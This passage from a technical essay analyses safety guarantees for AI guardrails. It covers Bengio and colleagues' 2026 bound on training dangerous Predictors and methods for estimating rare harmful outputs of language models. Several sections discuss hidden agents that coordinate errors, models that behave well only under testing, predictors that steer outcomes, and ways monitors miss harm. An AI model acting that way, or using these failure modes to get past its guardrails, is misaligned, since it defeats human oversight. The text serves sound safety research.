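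*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) replaces the human with a fallback policy that designers already know to be safe. The agent acts freely only while the harm so far, plus the most harm that any of its plausible models predicts, stays below a limit. The running total keeps many small risks from adding up unnoticed. For a scientific system, the fallback might be to run no experiment, which is safe only if delay is harmless.

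### Weakening the assumption that one theory is true

The harm bounds and the imitation theorems assume that the true theory is in the class. If it isn't, the posterior may never settle. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and only two theories, one biased towards heads and the other equally biased towards tails. The posterior comes arbitrarily close to certainty in each theory infinitely often.

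Suppose the two theories give heads a probability of 60 and 40 per cent, and only the 40 per cent theory predicts harm from some action. After 10,000 tosses, one theory typically leads the other by 58 bits. Even with α at 10^−14, the theory that predicts harm would be outside the plausible set about one time in five. The guardrail would then allow the action, and might forbid it again after more tosses.

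More data can also make a mistaken guarantee worse. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) simulates systems of three components that each succeed 60 per cent of the time. A fitted model supplies a lower limit on the chance that all three succeed, which should be correct in 95 per cent of cases. The limit was correct in 94 to 96 per cent of cases when the model was of the right kind, but with the wrong kind it was correct in only 36 per cent after 250 trials and 1 per cent after 2,000. The additional trials made the limit more precise around the wrong value, and the success rates of single components and pairs did not reveal the error.

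Some guarantees hold even if no theory in the class is true. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends PAC-Bayes bounds when the class is probably wrong. These bounds certify the expected performance of a distribution over policies even if none of the policies is optimal, but they are usually looser than bounds that assume a correct class. Good expected performance is also weak evidence about one-in-a-million events.

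A more promising approach lets each theory describe only part of the world. Each theory is a set of probability distributions, and the truth need only lie somewhere in the set. For example, the theory that the chance of heads is always between 40 and 60 per cent covers a fair coin, and also a coin whose bias changes with every toss but stays within that range. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) proves guarantees for learners that judge each option by its worst expected result under any distribution in such a set. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies the same idea for repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs, and compares the learner with one that knows the right set but not which distribution in it an adversary will pick. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026)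 applies a related form of worst-case planning to learning agents.

Partial theories could also make the cautious harm bound more practical, because they can be much shorter than complete ones. If the full truth takes 1,000 bits but a correct partial theory of the relevant danger takes 40, the required α rises from about 10^−303 to about 10^−14. Bengio and colleagues list harm bounds for partial theories as an open problem, and the guarantees for robust learners do not solve it because they concern reward lost over many decisions. But vague theories would make the guardrail overcautious again, since it must assume the worst case a theory allows. If the only theory put a drug's risk somewhere between 0 and 50 per cent, the guardrail would treat it as 50 per cent and refuse the drug even if it were harmless.

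## LawZero's 2026 proof and its assumption that dangerous predictors are rare

The cautious bounds on harm assume that the guardrail can use the exact posterior. In a working Scientist AI, the Predictor would only estimate posterior probabilities, and a badly trained one might rate harmful actions as safe. To address this risk, the 2026 safety argument by Bengio and colleagues includes a proof that bounds the chance of training a dangerous Predictor.

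The bound has the same form as Taylor's bound for quantilizers, but the options are Predictors rather than actions or theories. The base distribution is the distribution over randomly initialized networks, and training takes the place of the quantilizer's selection.

### What counts as a dangerous Predictor

A Predictor assigns a probability to every question in a very large fixed set. Its loss measures how far these probabilities are from the exact posterior's, and is zero only if they all match.

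Designers describe a harmful event, H, in ordinary language. For example, H might be that the system has made itself harder for people to inspect, retrain or shut down. Before the system releases an answer, the guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of H if the answer is released and if the system gives no answer. It converts both probabilities to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H by at least a set amount, α.

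A Predictor is dangerous if, even with this guardrail in place, its answers would together raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit, A_safe, compared with a system that never answers. Suppose H has a probability of one in a million if the system never answers, and A_safe is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. A Predictor is then dangerous if deploying it would raise the probability of H above about ten in a million. These probabilities come from the exact posterior, which may be wrong.

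The comparison with silence assumes that silence is safe. Bengio and colleagues note that a system whose refusals can do harm needs a separate analysis.

### The theorem and its proof

Random initialization almost never produces an accurate network, so training has to raise the probability of accurate networks enormously. A bound on how much training can raise the probability of any given network would therefore be too loose to be useful. Bengio and colleagues instead group Predictors with nearly the same loss into loss bands, and compare the fraction of dangerous Predictors in each band before and during training.

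R_shell is the largest dangerous fraction in any band at initialization. C_bad limits how much that fraction can grow: at every step of training, the dangerous fraction in each band is at most C_bad times its initial value. The theorem states that the probability of a dangerous Predictor at any step is at most C_bad × R_shell.

The proof multiplies each band's current dangerous fraction by the probability that training has reached that band, then adds up the results. Each dangerous fraction is at most C_bad × R_shell, and the probabilities add up to 1, so the total is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

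Here is an invented example with three bands and a C_bad of 1,000:

| Loss | Share of networks at initialization | Dangerous fraction at initialization | Share after training | Largest dangerous fraction after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | nearly all | 10^−12 | 0 | – |
| Medium | 10^−6 | 10^−10 | 10% | 10^−7 |
| Low | 10^−12 | 10^−9 | 90% | 10^−6 |

R_shell is 10^−9, so the theorem limits the risk to one in a million. Training made the low-loss band about a trillion times more probable, but this factor does not appear in the bound. Likewise, the odds between two theories that fit the data equally well do not depend on how much the data raised their probabilities.

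The bound differs from Taylor's in how much the designer controls:

| | Quantilizer | Trained Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | Chosen by the designer, such as human actions | Networks with random weights |
| Bound on the risk | 1/q × catastrophic share | C_bad × R_shell |
| Amplification | At most 1/q by construction | At most C_bad by assumption |

Bengio and colleagues describe the theorem as algebraic once one accepts the assumption about C_bad. A finite C_bad always exists, because there are finitely many bands and no fraction exceeds 1, but it may be so large that the bound exceeds 100 per cent. The safety case therefore depends on the arguments that both factors are small.

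### Harm that needs many errors

Bengio had argued that dangerous Predictors are rare before the proof appeared. In a 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, he estimated that predictors with goals of their own occupy an exponentially small volume in the space of all predictors.

The 2026 paper considers harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause. A Predictor would usually have to underestimate danger on many questions, in ways that support the same plan, while staying accurate enough elsewhere for people to keep using it. Most ways of being slightly wrong do not fit this pattern.

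The paper's example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Here H is severe psychological harm to many users who were healthy before using it. To cause H, the chatbot would have to influence each of them gradually, and the guardrail would have to approve every step. Suppose there are 100 users with 100 critical turns each, and 1 per cent of the Predictors in a loss band would wrongly approve any particular turn. If the errors were independent, the fraction that approved all 10,000 turns would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

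Bengio and colleagues call the 1 per cent figure illustrative and say the theorem does not assume independence. R_shell is the actual fraction of Predictors that make the whole pattern of errors, whatever the reason.

A single false assumption could produce that pattern. Suppose 1 per cent of the Predictors in the band predict that emotional dependence on a chatbot never harms healthy people. These Predictors approve all 10,000 turns, and the others approve none. Each error still occurs in 1 per cent of the Predictors, but the dangerous fraction is now 1 per cent too.

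In between, the errors might have several independent causes, each present in 1 per cent of Predictors:

| Independent causes of the 10,000 errors | Dangerous fraction | Largest C_bad that keeps the risk to one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10^−20,000 | 10^19,994 |
| 100, one for each user | 10^−200 | 10^194 |
| 5 | 10^−10 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1% | none |

No C_bad is small enough in the last row, because C_bad is at least 1.

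Shared causes are likely in a network that uses the same weights to answer every question, and the paper's case for accuracy depends on them. Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to learn one representation of a fact, such as whether a compound has a certain property, and to use it to explain many statements by different people. If that representation is false, it can make thousands of answers worse at once.

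The paper partly answers this. A false belief would tend to conflict with paraphrases, with the consequences of other beliefs and with the data, and the loss penalizes such conflicts. The training objective must also give questions about harm at least a fixed share of its weight. But if that share is 1 per cent and the false belief affects one harm question in a thousand, it affects only about one hundred-thousandth of the total weight, so a Predictor that holds it could still have a low loss. A false belief that the Predictor applies consistently may also conflict with very few paraphrases.

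A hidden agent inside the network would be another shared cause of errors. Bengio and colleagues reply that the theorem covers every dangerous Predictor, whether its errors come from an agent, ordinary approximation error or a belief in some hidden strategist. This is correct, but it does not show that agents are rare. An agent needs only one aim to coordinate 10,000 errors, so the number of errors is little evidence of how often a random network contains such an agent.

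### Training without a reward for consequences

Even if dangerous Predictors are rare at initialization, training could make them common. Reinforcement learning on real outcomes might do this, because it would reward a Predictor for influencing people in the rewarded direction. The 2026 specification forbids any training signal that depends on the effects of deploying the Predictor's answers. For instance, developers may not choose between saved versions of the network by how well they predicted after release, because a version can also score well by making its predictions come true. Observations from deployment may enter the dataset only for a later training run.

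The Predictor still has to predict the effects of its own answers. For example, forecasting a bank run can cause one, and forecasting that there won't be a run can prevent it. If several forecasts would each come true once released, separate software picks one using explicit rules that people can inspect, such as choosing the forecast with the lowest probability of harm.

Bengio and colleagues express the neutrality they want as a symmetry. Some relabellings of future events leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if it gives the same answer to a question and its relabelled version. The exact posterior has this property because these relabellings change neither the prior nor the data. A Predictor may lack it partway through training, so the requirement applies to the training process,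 which must treat a Predictor and its relabelled version alike.

The paper illustrates the idea with a number that moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right is whatever the Predictor forecasts, as long as the forecast is between 25 and 75 per cent. A Predictor could therefore steer the number toward 10 by forecasting that a step to the right is likely when the number is below 10 and unlikely when it is above 10. Swapping left and right leaves the prior unchanged. A consequence-invariant Predictor that pushes right at 5 must therefore push left just as strongly at −5, so it cannot steer toward 10 from every starting point.

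The protection is incomplete even here, because a Predictor that steers positive numbers toward 10 and negative numbers toward −10 satisfies the symmetry. If the number starts at 5 and the Predictor pushes as hard as it can, the number reaches 10 before 0 more than 99 per cent of the time. Bengio and colleagues point out that the symmetry also allows steering toward zero, and that the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist, which they do not analyse. They also leave open exactly how the symmetry relates to the ban on training signals from consequences.

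The ban on rewarding consequences removes the most direct cause of a large C_bad but does not limit its size, because training could still favour dangerous Predictors by accident. For example, the ability to plan helps a network predict people who make plans. Suppose that only one in a billion random networks in a low-loss band has a general ability to plan, and that all the dangerous networks are among them. If training nearly always produces that ability, C_bad could be about a billion.

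### A bound for each loss band

C_bad × R_shell may combine the worst amplification in one band with the worst dangerous fraction in another. An appendix to the 2026 paper gives a sharper bound for each band separately. In simplified notation, the dangerous fraction of a band during training is at most

N × I × T × e^−S.

The factor e^−S is the fraction of Predictors that show one particular harmful pattern of errors, under a neutral distribution that spreads probability evenly over the band. N is the number of such patterns. I, the initialization distortion, is how many times more common dangerous Predictors are among real random networks than under the neutral distribution. T is the largest factor by which training could raise the dangerous fraction through features such as gradient size or optimizer state.

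Suppose that one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in the band as a whole, but one in a million is dangerous among those with unusually small gradients. T is then at least 1,000, because training might end up with only the small-gradient Predictors. Bengio and colleagues suggest measuring whether such features predict dangerous behaviour among Predictors with the same loss. The bound also assumes that training changes the weights of Predictors within a band only through the features on the list.

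LawZero expects the initialization distortion, I, to be harmless or even helpful, because a network that starts with all its probabilities near 50 per cent rarely rates a harm as very improbable and so is unlikely to make the errors that let danger through. But this argument considers errors one at a time, and I could be enormous if many errors share a cause. If the neutral distribution gives the 10,000 chatbot errors a probability of 10^−20,000, while one random network in 10^30 makes them all because of a single false belief, then I is at least 10^19,970, and rarity under the neutral distribution is almost no evidence of rarity among real networks.

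The specification starts from random weights rather than from a language model that has already learned to imitate people. Starting from a language model would change the base distribution, and dangerous patterns that are rare among random networks might be common among pretrained ones. Bengio and colleagues suggest that experiments starting from a language model could provide evidence about the design's safety and accuracy, but the argument that dangerous predictors are rare does not apply to those experiments.

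To estimate e^−S, the appendix works out a simple case. It treats the Predictors in a band as points spread evenly over a sphere with d dimensions, one for each independent way of being wrong. Of these, m concern the harm. On average, the harm-related errors make up a share p = m/d of the total squared error. A dangerous Predictor must have a larger share, v. The probability of this is at most e^(−dD/2), where

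D = p ln(p/v) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − v)).

The appendix prints the bound with p and v swapped, which makes it too strong. With d = 1,000, m = 2 and v = 2 per cent, the exact probability is about one in 24,000, but the printed formula gives an upper bound of one in 1.3 million.

The correct formula still gives extremely small numbers when harm requires unusually large errors. In the table, d is a million and m is 10,000. Bengio and colleagues expect log N and log T to grow at most linearly with m. The last column uses log N = log T = m and I = 1.

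| Size of error needed for harm, relative to a typical error | Upper limit on e^−S | Upper limit including N and T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 2 | 10^−3,600 | none |
| 3 | 10^−13,000 | 10^−4,700 |
| 5 | 10^−53,000 | 10^−44,000 |

As a Predictor becomes more accurate, its typical errors shrink, so the errors needed for harm become more unusual. This gives some support to the claim in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, that accuracy and safety reinforce each other. But a large number of questions is not enough for safety, because if harm requires errors only twice the typical size, adding more unrelated questions to the million hardly changes the limit on e^−S.

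Using a sphere also means assuming that an error of a given size adds the same loss on every question. If errors on harm questions add only a quarter as much loss, they are typically twice as large. An error twice the original typical size is then ordinary on those questions, and the limit in the second row no longer applies. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can collapse if harmful errors add little loss, which is one reason to give harm questions enough weight in training.

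### The safety of the exact posterior

The theorem compares a Predictor with the exact posterior, so it cannot show that the posterior itself is safe. Bengio and colleagues assume this separately, by requiring that a Predictor that matched the posterior perfectly would, with its guardrail, raise the log-odds of H by at most A_safe over the whole deployment.

The guardrail's rule for single answers does not guarantee this. Suppose α is 0.001 and the system releases a million answers. If each raises the log-odds of H by slightly less than α and the increases add up, the total could approach 1,000, far above the A_safe limit of 2.3. Keeping the total within that limit would require an α of about 0.000002. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers, but leave the rules for this to later work.

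A smaller α does not help if the posterior underestimates the harm. Suppose a project is certain to cause H, but the only theory that predicts this is 40 bits longer than a harmless-looking theory that fits the data equally well. The longer theory then gets less than a trillionth of the posterior probability. If H otherwise has a probability of one in a million, then under the posterior, releasing an answer that recommends the project raises the log-odds of H by less than 0.000001, so the guardrail would release the answer even with α at 0.000002. A Predictor that matched the posterior perfectly would also count as safe under the definition, because the definition uses the same mistaken posterior.

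The proof works with any prior. Even if an attacker had written the prior so that the posterior underestimated a certain harm, C_bad × R_shell would still bound the chance of a Predictor that is dangerous under the proof's definition. Bengio and colleagues exclude such engineering of the prior or the data from the scope of their argument. They recommend a broad, neutral prior, such as one that favours short descriptions, and prove that if such a prior treats some futures alike, conditioning it on data does not make the posterior favour any of them. The posterior can still contain false theories, including theories with hidden agents.

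According to an appendix, a theory about a malicious agent that came to dominate the posterior would show up in the system's explanations. It would also assign a high probability to the agent's harmful acts, which would make the guardrail more cautious. This is a good reply for theories that explicitly predict harm, but it doesn't help with a theory in which the agent's influence makes a dangerous project look safe, because that theory lowers the estimated harm.

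Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler result for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. With enough training, the Predictor approaches the exact posterior, so the deployed system approaches the posterior's level of safety. This result doesn't depend on C_bad or R_shell, but it does require accurate training and a safe posterior. It also doesn't cover Predictors that are still far from the posterior, which the main theorem was meant to cover.

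### Testing whether dangerous Predictors are rare

Bengio and colleagues say that neither R_shell nor C_bad can be calculated directly in practice, but they propose a way to refute the claim that R_shell is small. Researchers would create many networks with different random weights, train many others separately, and record the losses of both groups. They would then search narrow loss bands for dangerous Predictors, especially the bands where training tends to end. Finding many in one band would count against a small R_shell, but finding none would not prove that R_shell is small, partly because sampling is limited.

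They suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics that estimate how many states a system has at each energy, with loss in place of energy. Another option is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a training method that adds random noise at each step so that the network explores many solutions instead of settling on one. This noise might also reduce C_bad by spreading training more evenly over a band, but nobody knows yet by how much.

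Searches among trained networks mostly measure the product of the two factors, C_bad and R_shell. If 30 of 1,000 independently trained Predictors were dangerous, C_bad × R_shell would probably be at least 2 per cent, and the safety case would fail for that setting whichever factor was responsible. To measure R_shell alone, researchers would need random networks that already have a low loss, which are very rare.

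Researchers also need the exact posterior to decide whether a Predictor is dangerous. They could compute it in a small artificial world, such as the exploding slot machine with its 1,024 theories. They could then train Predictors on part of the data, plant a few facts that bear on many harm questions, and count how often errors occur together. Frequent joint errors would undermine the independence calculation in the chatbot example, even if each error was rare. A small world could not show how often such errors occur in a Predictor trained on most of human writing.

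The result of such a test would also depend on A_safe. With a stricter limit, each certified Predictor is safer, but more Predictors count as dangerous, which may raise R_shell. The theorem provides no rule for choosing the limit.

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a measurement of R_shell or C_bad, or a detailed technical reply to the theorem. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) presents the paper as a formal safety case for an AI that would watch, judge and block other models. LawZero describes the proof as a formal case that depends on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee.

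## Measuring how often a distribution produces catastrophic outputs

The safe-base requirement limits the probability of a catastrophic output, so the most direct check is to sample many outputs and count the catastrophic ones. This works for common failures, but rare ones require an enormous number of samples, and someone has to judge every sample correctly.

### Counting clean draws

If a distribution produces a catastrophic output with probability p, the chance that n independent draws contain no catastrophe is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np). This falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3, so n draws without a catastrophe put a 95 per cent upper limit of about 3/n on p. A limit of one in a thousand takes about three thousand such draws, and a limit of one in a billion takes about three billion. A single catastrophe in the sample raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

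Generating that many draws is feasible for a large company. ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*). Judging the draws is harder. One person judging a draw every minute without a break would need about 5,700 years to judge three billion. An automatic judge is faster but makes mistakes. If it misses half of all catastrophes, the limit doubles to 6/n, and if it misses every catastrophe of a certain kind, the sample gives no limit for that kind. If it wrongly flags one harmless draw in 10,000, people would have 300,000 false alarms to check.

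Selection can multiply the risk by a factor of K, so keeping the final risk below r requires a catastrophic share of at most r/K in the base distribution. Confirming that takes about 3K/r draws with no catastrophic outputs. The table uses a final risk of one in a million.

| Selection | Amplification factor | Largest acceptable share | Clean draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10^−6 | 3 million |
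| Quantilizer with q = 1/1,000 | 1,000 | 10^−9 | 3 billion |
| Conditioning on a goal that one plan in 100,000 achieves | up to 100,000 | 10^−11 | 300 billion |
| Conditioning on data, true theory of 30 bits | up to 10^9 | 10^−15 | 3 × 10^15 |
| Conditioning on data, true theory of 100 bits | up to 10^30 | 10^−36 | 3 × 10^36 |

A designer can avoid most of the judging by testing what the system selects. For the quantilizer, this means generating three billion options, ranking them and judging only the top three million. But the result holds only for the utility function used for the ranking, whereas Taylor's bound holds for all utility functions.

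### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Counting uses only whether each answer was harmful. A language model also gives every possible answer a probability, and a harmful answer's probability can reveal the risk long before that answer appears. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to predict how a model will behave over far more queries than anyone has tested.

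One forecasting method starts by measuring each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. It converts each p to a score, −ln(−ln p). Using the ten highest scores in the test set, it fits a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high, then extends the line to rarer queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, predicts such a line for many distributions.

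If the line holds, −ln p for the riskiest query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this invented example, the first two rows come from a test and the others are forecasts:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 340 |

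Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each. In most tests, p was the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a model can calculate in a single pass without producing the sentence. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest p among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of this kind, including some with only 100 initial queries, 72 per cent were that close. The method's forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

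Measuring only one fixed sentence misses every rewording of the same information. In a smaller test, the researchers therefore sampled 100 to 500 answers to each query and searched them for a keyword that indicated the information. With this method, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

These tests covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, and the test queries came from the same source as the later ones. They did not cover changes in users' behaviour, such as attackers adapting as they learn what works. Each line is fitted to only ten points, so the forecast also depends heavily on which queries happen to be in the test set.

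A more basic problem for a safe-base test is that the line is reliable only if extreme cases continue the pattern of less extreme ones. The programs with a switch that Cohen and colleagues described don't meet this condition, because the ten riskiest test cases give no evidence about what happens after the switch.

### Making the rare output common

Importance sampling estimates a small probability by drawing from an altered distribution in which the event is common, then correcting for the alteration. Suppose an event has probability one in a billion under the original model and one in ten under the altered one, and that the alteration multiplied the probability of every form of the event by the same factor, 10^8. Each occurrence is then given a weight of 10^−8. A thousand draws would contain about 100 occurrences, so the estimate would be about 100 × 10^−8 / 1,000, or one in a billion.

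In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested this on three small language models with one, two and four layers. They estimated the probability that a random input, such as a jumble of Python code, would make a particular token the model's most probable next one. To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs of each of eight types through each model. They then chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for plain sampling to find most of these events even once.

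Two importance sampling methods gave the best estimates. One changed the token probabilities at each input position separately and did better on the smaller models. The other took a random walk through whole inputs and did better on the larger models, probably because their outputs depend more on combinations of tokens.

However, Wu and Hilton scored each method after adjusting its estimates to fit the known answers, which a designer would not have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the methods without this adjustment. Both importance sampling methods often found no input that triggered the rarest events, so they estimated the probability as zero. This error is especially dangerous in a safety test because it makes the distribution look safe.

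Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to whole answers. They made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with harmful answers, then corrected the estimates for the shift. On 313 harmful requests, the method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The reference values came from 10,000 plain samples per request, which is too few to confirm estimates far below one in 10,000.

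The same study shows that one harmless answer is weak evidence of safety. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests when it answered each once with its most probable words. When it answered each 10,000 times with some randomness, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For one request to the model Phi-4, harmless-looking changes of wording raised the estimated probability of harm from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. The reference samples were far too few to check the lower figure, but a safety estimate for one wording is clearly a poor guide to the safety of another.

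Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) checked this approach on rarer events in generated text than anyone else has, in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They trained a copy of the model to make the event more likely, with a penalty for diverging from the original. Most of their events were a particular token appearing in a passage of 10 to 50 tokens. They could calculate the true probabilities of these events accurately because the model outputs the token's probability at every step, even when it picks another token.

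For 60 events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million on the small model GPT-2, 128 samples typically gave an estimate within a factor of about 15 in 95 per cent of repeated runs. Training the copy took another 38,400 samples. Plain sampling would need about 100 billion draws to estimate the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to within 10 per cent, compared with three billion to put a limit on it.

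The advantage shrank when the event required several tokens. For passages that had to contain three given tokens in a fixed order, the method was about 35 times more efficient than plain sampling for the rarest combination, but about 60 times less efficient for the most common one. Harmful plans are more like these combinations than like single tokens, since many different texts can describe the same plan.

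All these methods depend on the altered model covering the important ways the event can happen. If 99 per cent of an event's probability comes from a route that the altered model almost never takes, a typical sample will include only the other routes, and the estimate will be about 100 times too low. Yang and colleagues warn that the weights of the observed samples can look stable even then, so they cannot guarantee that nothing is missing. Their method also needs a training signal that points toward every major form of the event, and Angell and colleagues' method needs examples of unsafe behaviour. Both the signal and the examples are hard to supply for a catastrophe that nobody has imagined.

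Liu and colleagues sample from the unaltered model. They start many answers, pause them at intervals, copy those that seem to be heading toward the event and reduce the number of others. Each copy gets a share of the original's weight, so the total stays the same. Suppose ten of 1,000 answers seem to be heading toward the event. Together they carry 1 per cent of the weight, so if 500 copies replace them, each copy carries 0.002 per cent. If five of those copies end in the event, they add 0.01 per cent to the estimate. The estimate is correct on average even if the signal used to choose which answers to copy is poor, but a single run can then easily return zero.

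### Estimates without finding an example

Wu and Hilton also tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from a model's internal activations. They recorded the activations just before the output for a set of ordinary inputs and split each record into two uncorrelated parts. Combining every first part with every second part turned 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Their estimate was the fraction of these that would produce the target token.

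The method did worse than importance sampling in their tests. It treats the two parts as independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. Parulekar and Liu found that the method tends to overestimate the probability of the rarest events. They propose an alternative that moves toward the event through a series of thresholds, much as one could estimate a one-in-a-billion chance as the product of nine one-in-ten chances. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, the alternative was more accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as accurate on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method did better because it errs on the high side. A designer checking a base distribution would usually prefer an overestimate to an underestimate.

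Estimates from a model's internals can work even when searching for inputs is infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. We can't feasibly find an input that produces a given hash, but we can easily estimate the hash's probability by treating the hashes as random.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate from a network's weights how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer, without running any inputs through the network. With as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples, their method estimated probabilities of around two in a million with an error of less than 30 per cent. The networks were simple and had random weights, and the researchers have good guarantees only for such networks. They expect that applying the method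 to trained networks will require information about the training process.

LawZero's proof also starts from random networks, but its proposed test counts the dangerous networks among many, whereas Wu and colleagues average over the inputs to one network.

### When the samples are theories

A test could draw theories from the prior or from the posterior. Draws from the prior are almost useless, because a particular theory of 100 bits has about one chance in 4 × 10^20 of appearing among three billion draws, yet data could later make it almost certain. Draws from the posterior test the distribution the system would use, but the result holds only until more data arrive. After thirty observations that each eliminate half of the remaining weight, a limit of one in a billion would be uninformative.

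A simplicity prior has one advantage over a language model's distribution, which is that its probabilities follow from description lengths. If someone finds a dangerous theory that is 20 bits longer than an honest one and fits the data equally well, its posterior is about a millionth of the honest theory's. If the honest theory holds at least half of the posterior, the dangerous share is at least about one in two million. This shows, without any sampling, that the distribution fails a one-in-a-billion requirement. Failing to find such a theory would not show that the distribution meets the requirement.

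Judging each sample is also much harder than looking for a token. A theory does harm only through its use, so a judge has to consider what questions people might ask and what they would do with the answers. If a catastrophic theory gives a disastrous answer to one question in a million, a judge who tries 1,000 random questions has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding that answer. The upper limit from n clean theories then rises from 3/n to 3,000/n, so a limit of one in a billion requires three trillion theories. The judge also has to know the right answer to every question, including questions about experiments that nobody has done.

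Random questions are even less informative about a theory with a hidden agent, because checks against known results only confirm the theory's accuracy. If the agent can tell a test from a decision with real consequences, it will pass the test too. For AI models that behave well only during testing, Wu and Hilton suggest using a range of inputs wide enough to give every situation the model might encounter in use at least a tiny probability, then estimating how often the model does something catastrophic across that range. This requires a definition of catastrophe so strict that a well-behaved model would never meet it by accident. False predictions of safety don't fit such a definition, because theories without a hidden agent make them too.

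Reading the theory may work better than testing it. Suppose its text contains a rule that makes predictions wrong whenever the first 40 bits of a hash of the question are zero. Sampling would need about a trillion questions to find one case, but a reader can calculate the probability immediately. This requires the rule to be visible in the text, so it does not work for Christiano's simulated universe, where the deception appears nowhere in the program.

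Checking predictions for errors won't identify true theories that would enable mass harm. Specialists have to decide whether a theory would help an attacker more than existing knowledge does, and their answer may change when equipment becomes cheaper or a vaccine becomes available. Liu and colleagues' method helps a little, since its samples and weights remain valid when the definition of the event changes, but the specialists would still have to judge the samples again.

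There are too few specialists to check a one-in-a-billion requirement directly. Twenty people who each assessed 20 theories a day, 250 days a year, would assess 100,000 a year. If all the theories were harmless, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of catastrophic ones would be 3 in 100,000 after a year, and lowering it to one in a billion would take 30,000 years.

An automatic judge could learn from the specialists' decisions, but it would need testing too. If it caught all of 300 known hazardous theories, its miss rate for theories of that kind would probably be below 1 per cent. The result would not extend to new kinds of hazard, and the test collection would itself be dangerous to keep. If the specialists disagree about one theory in a thousand and agree that the rest are harmless, the measured share of hazardous theories could be anywhere from zero to one in a thousand, depending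 on whose labels count. One in a thousand is a million times the one-in-a-billion limit.
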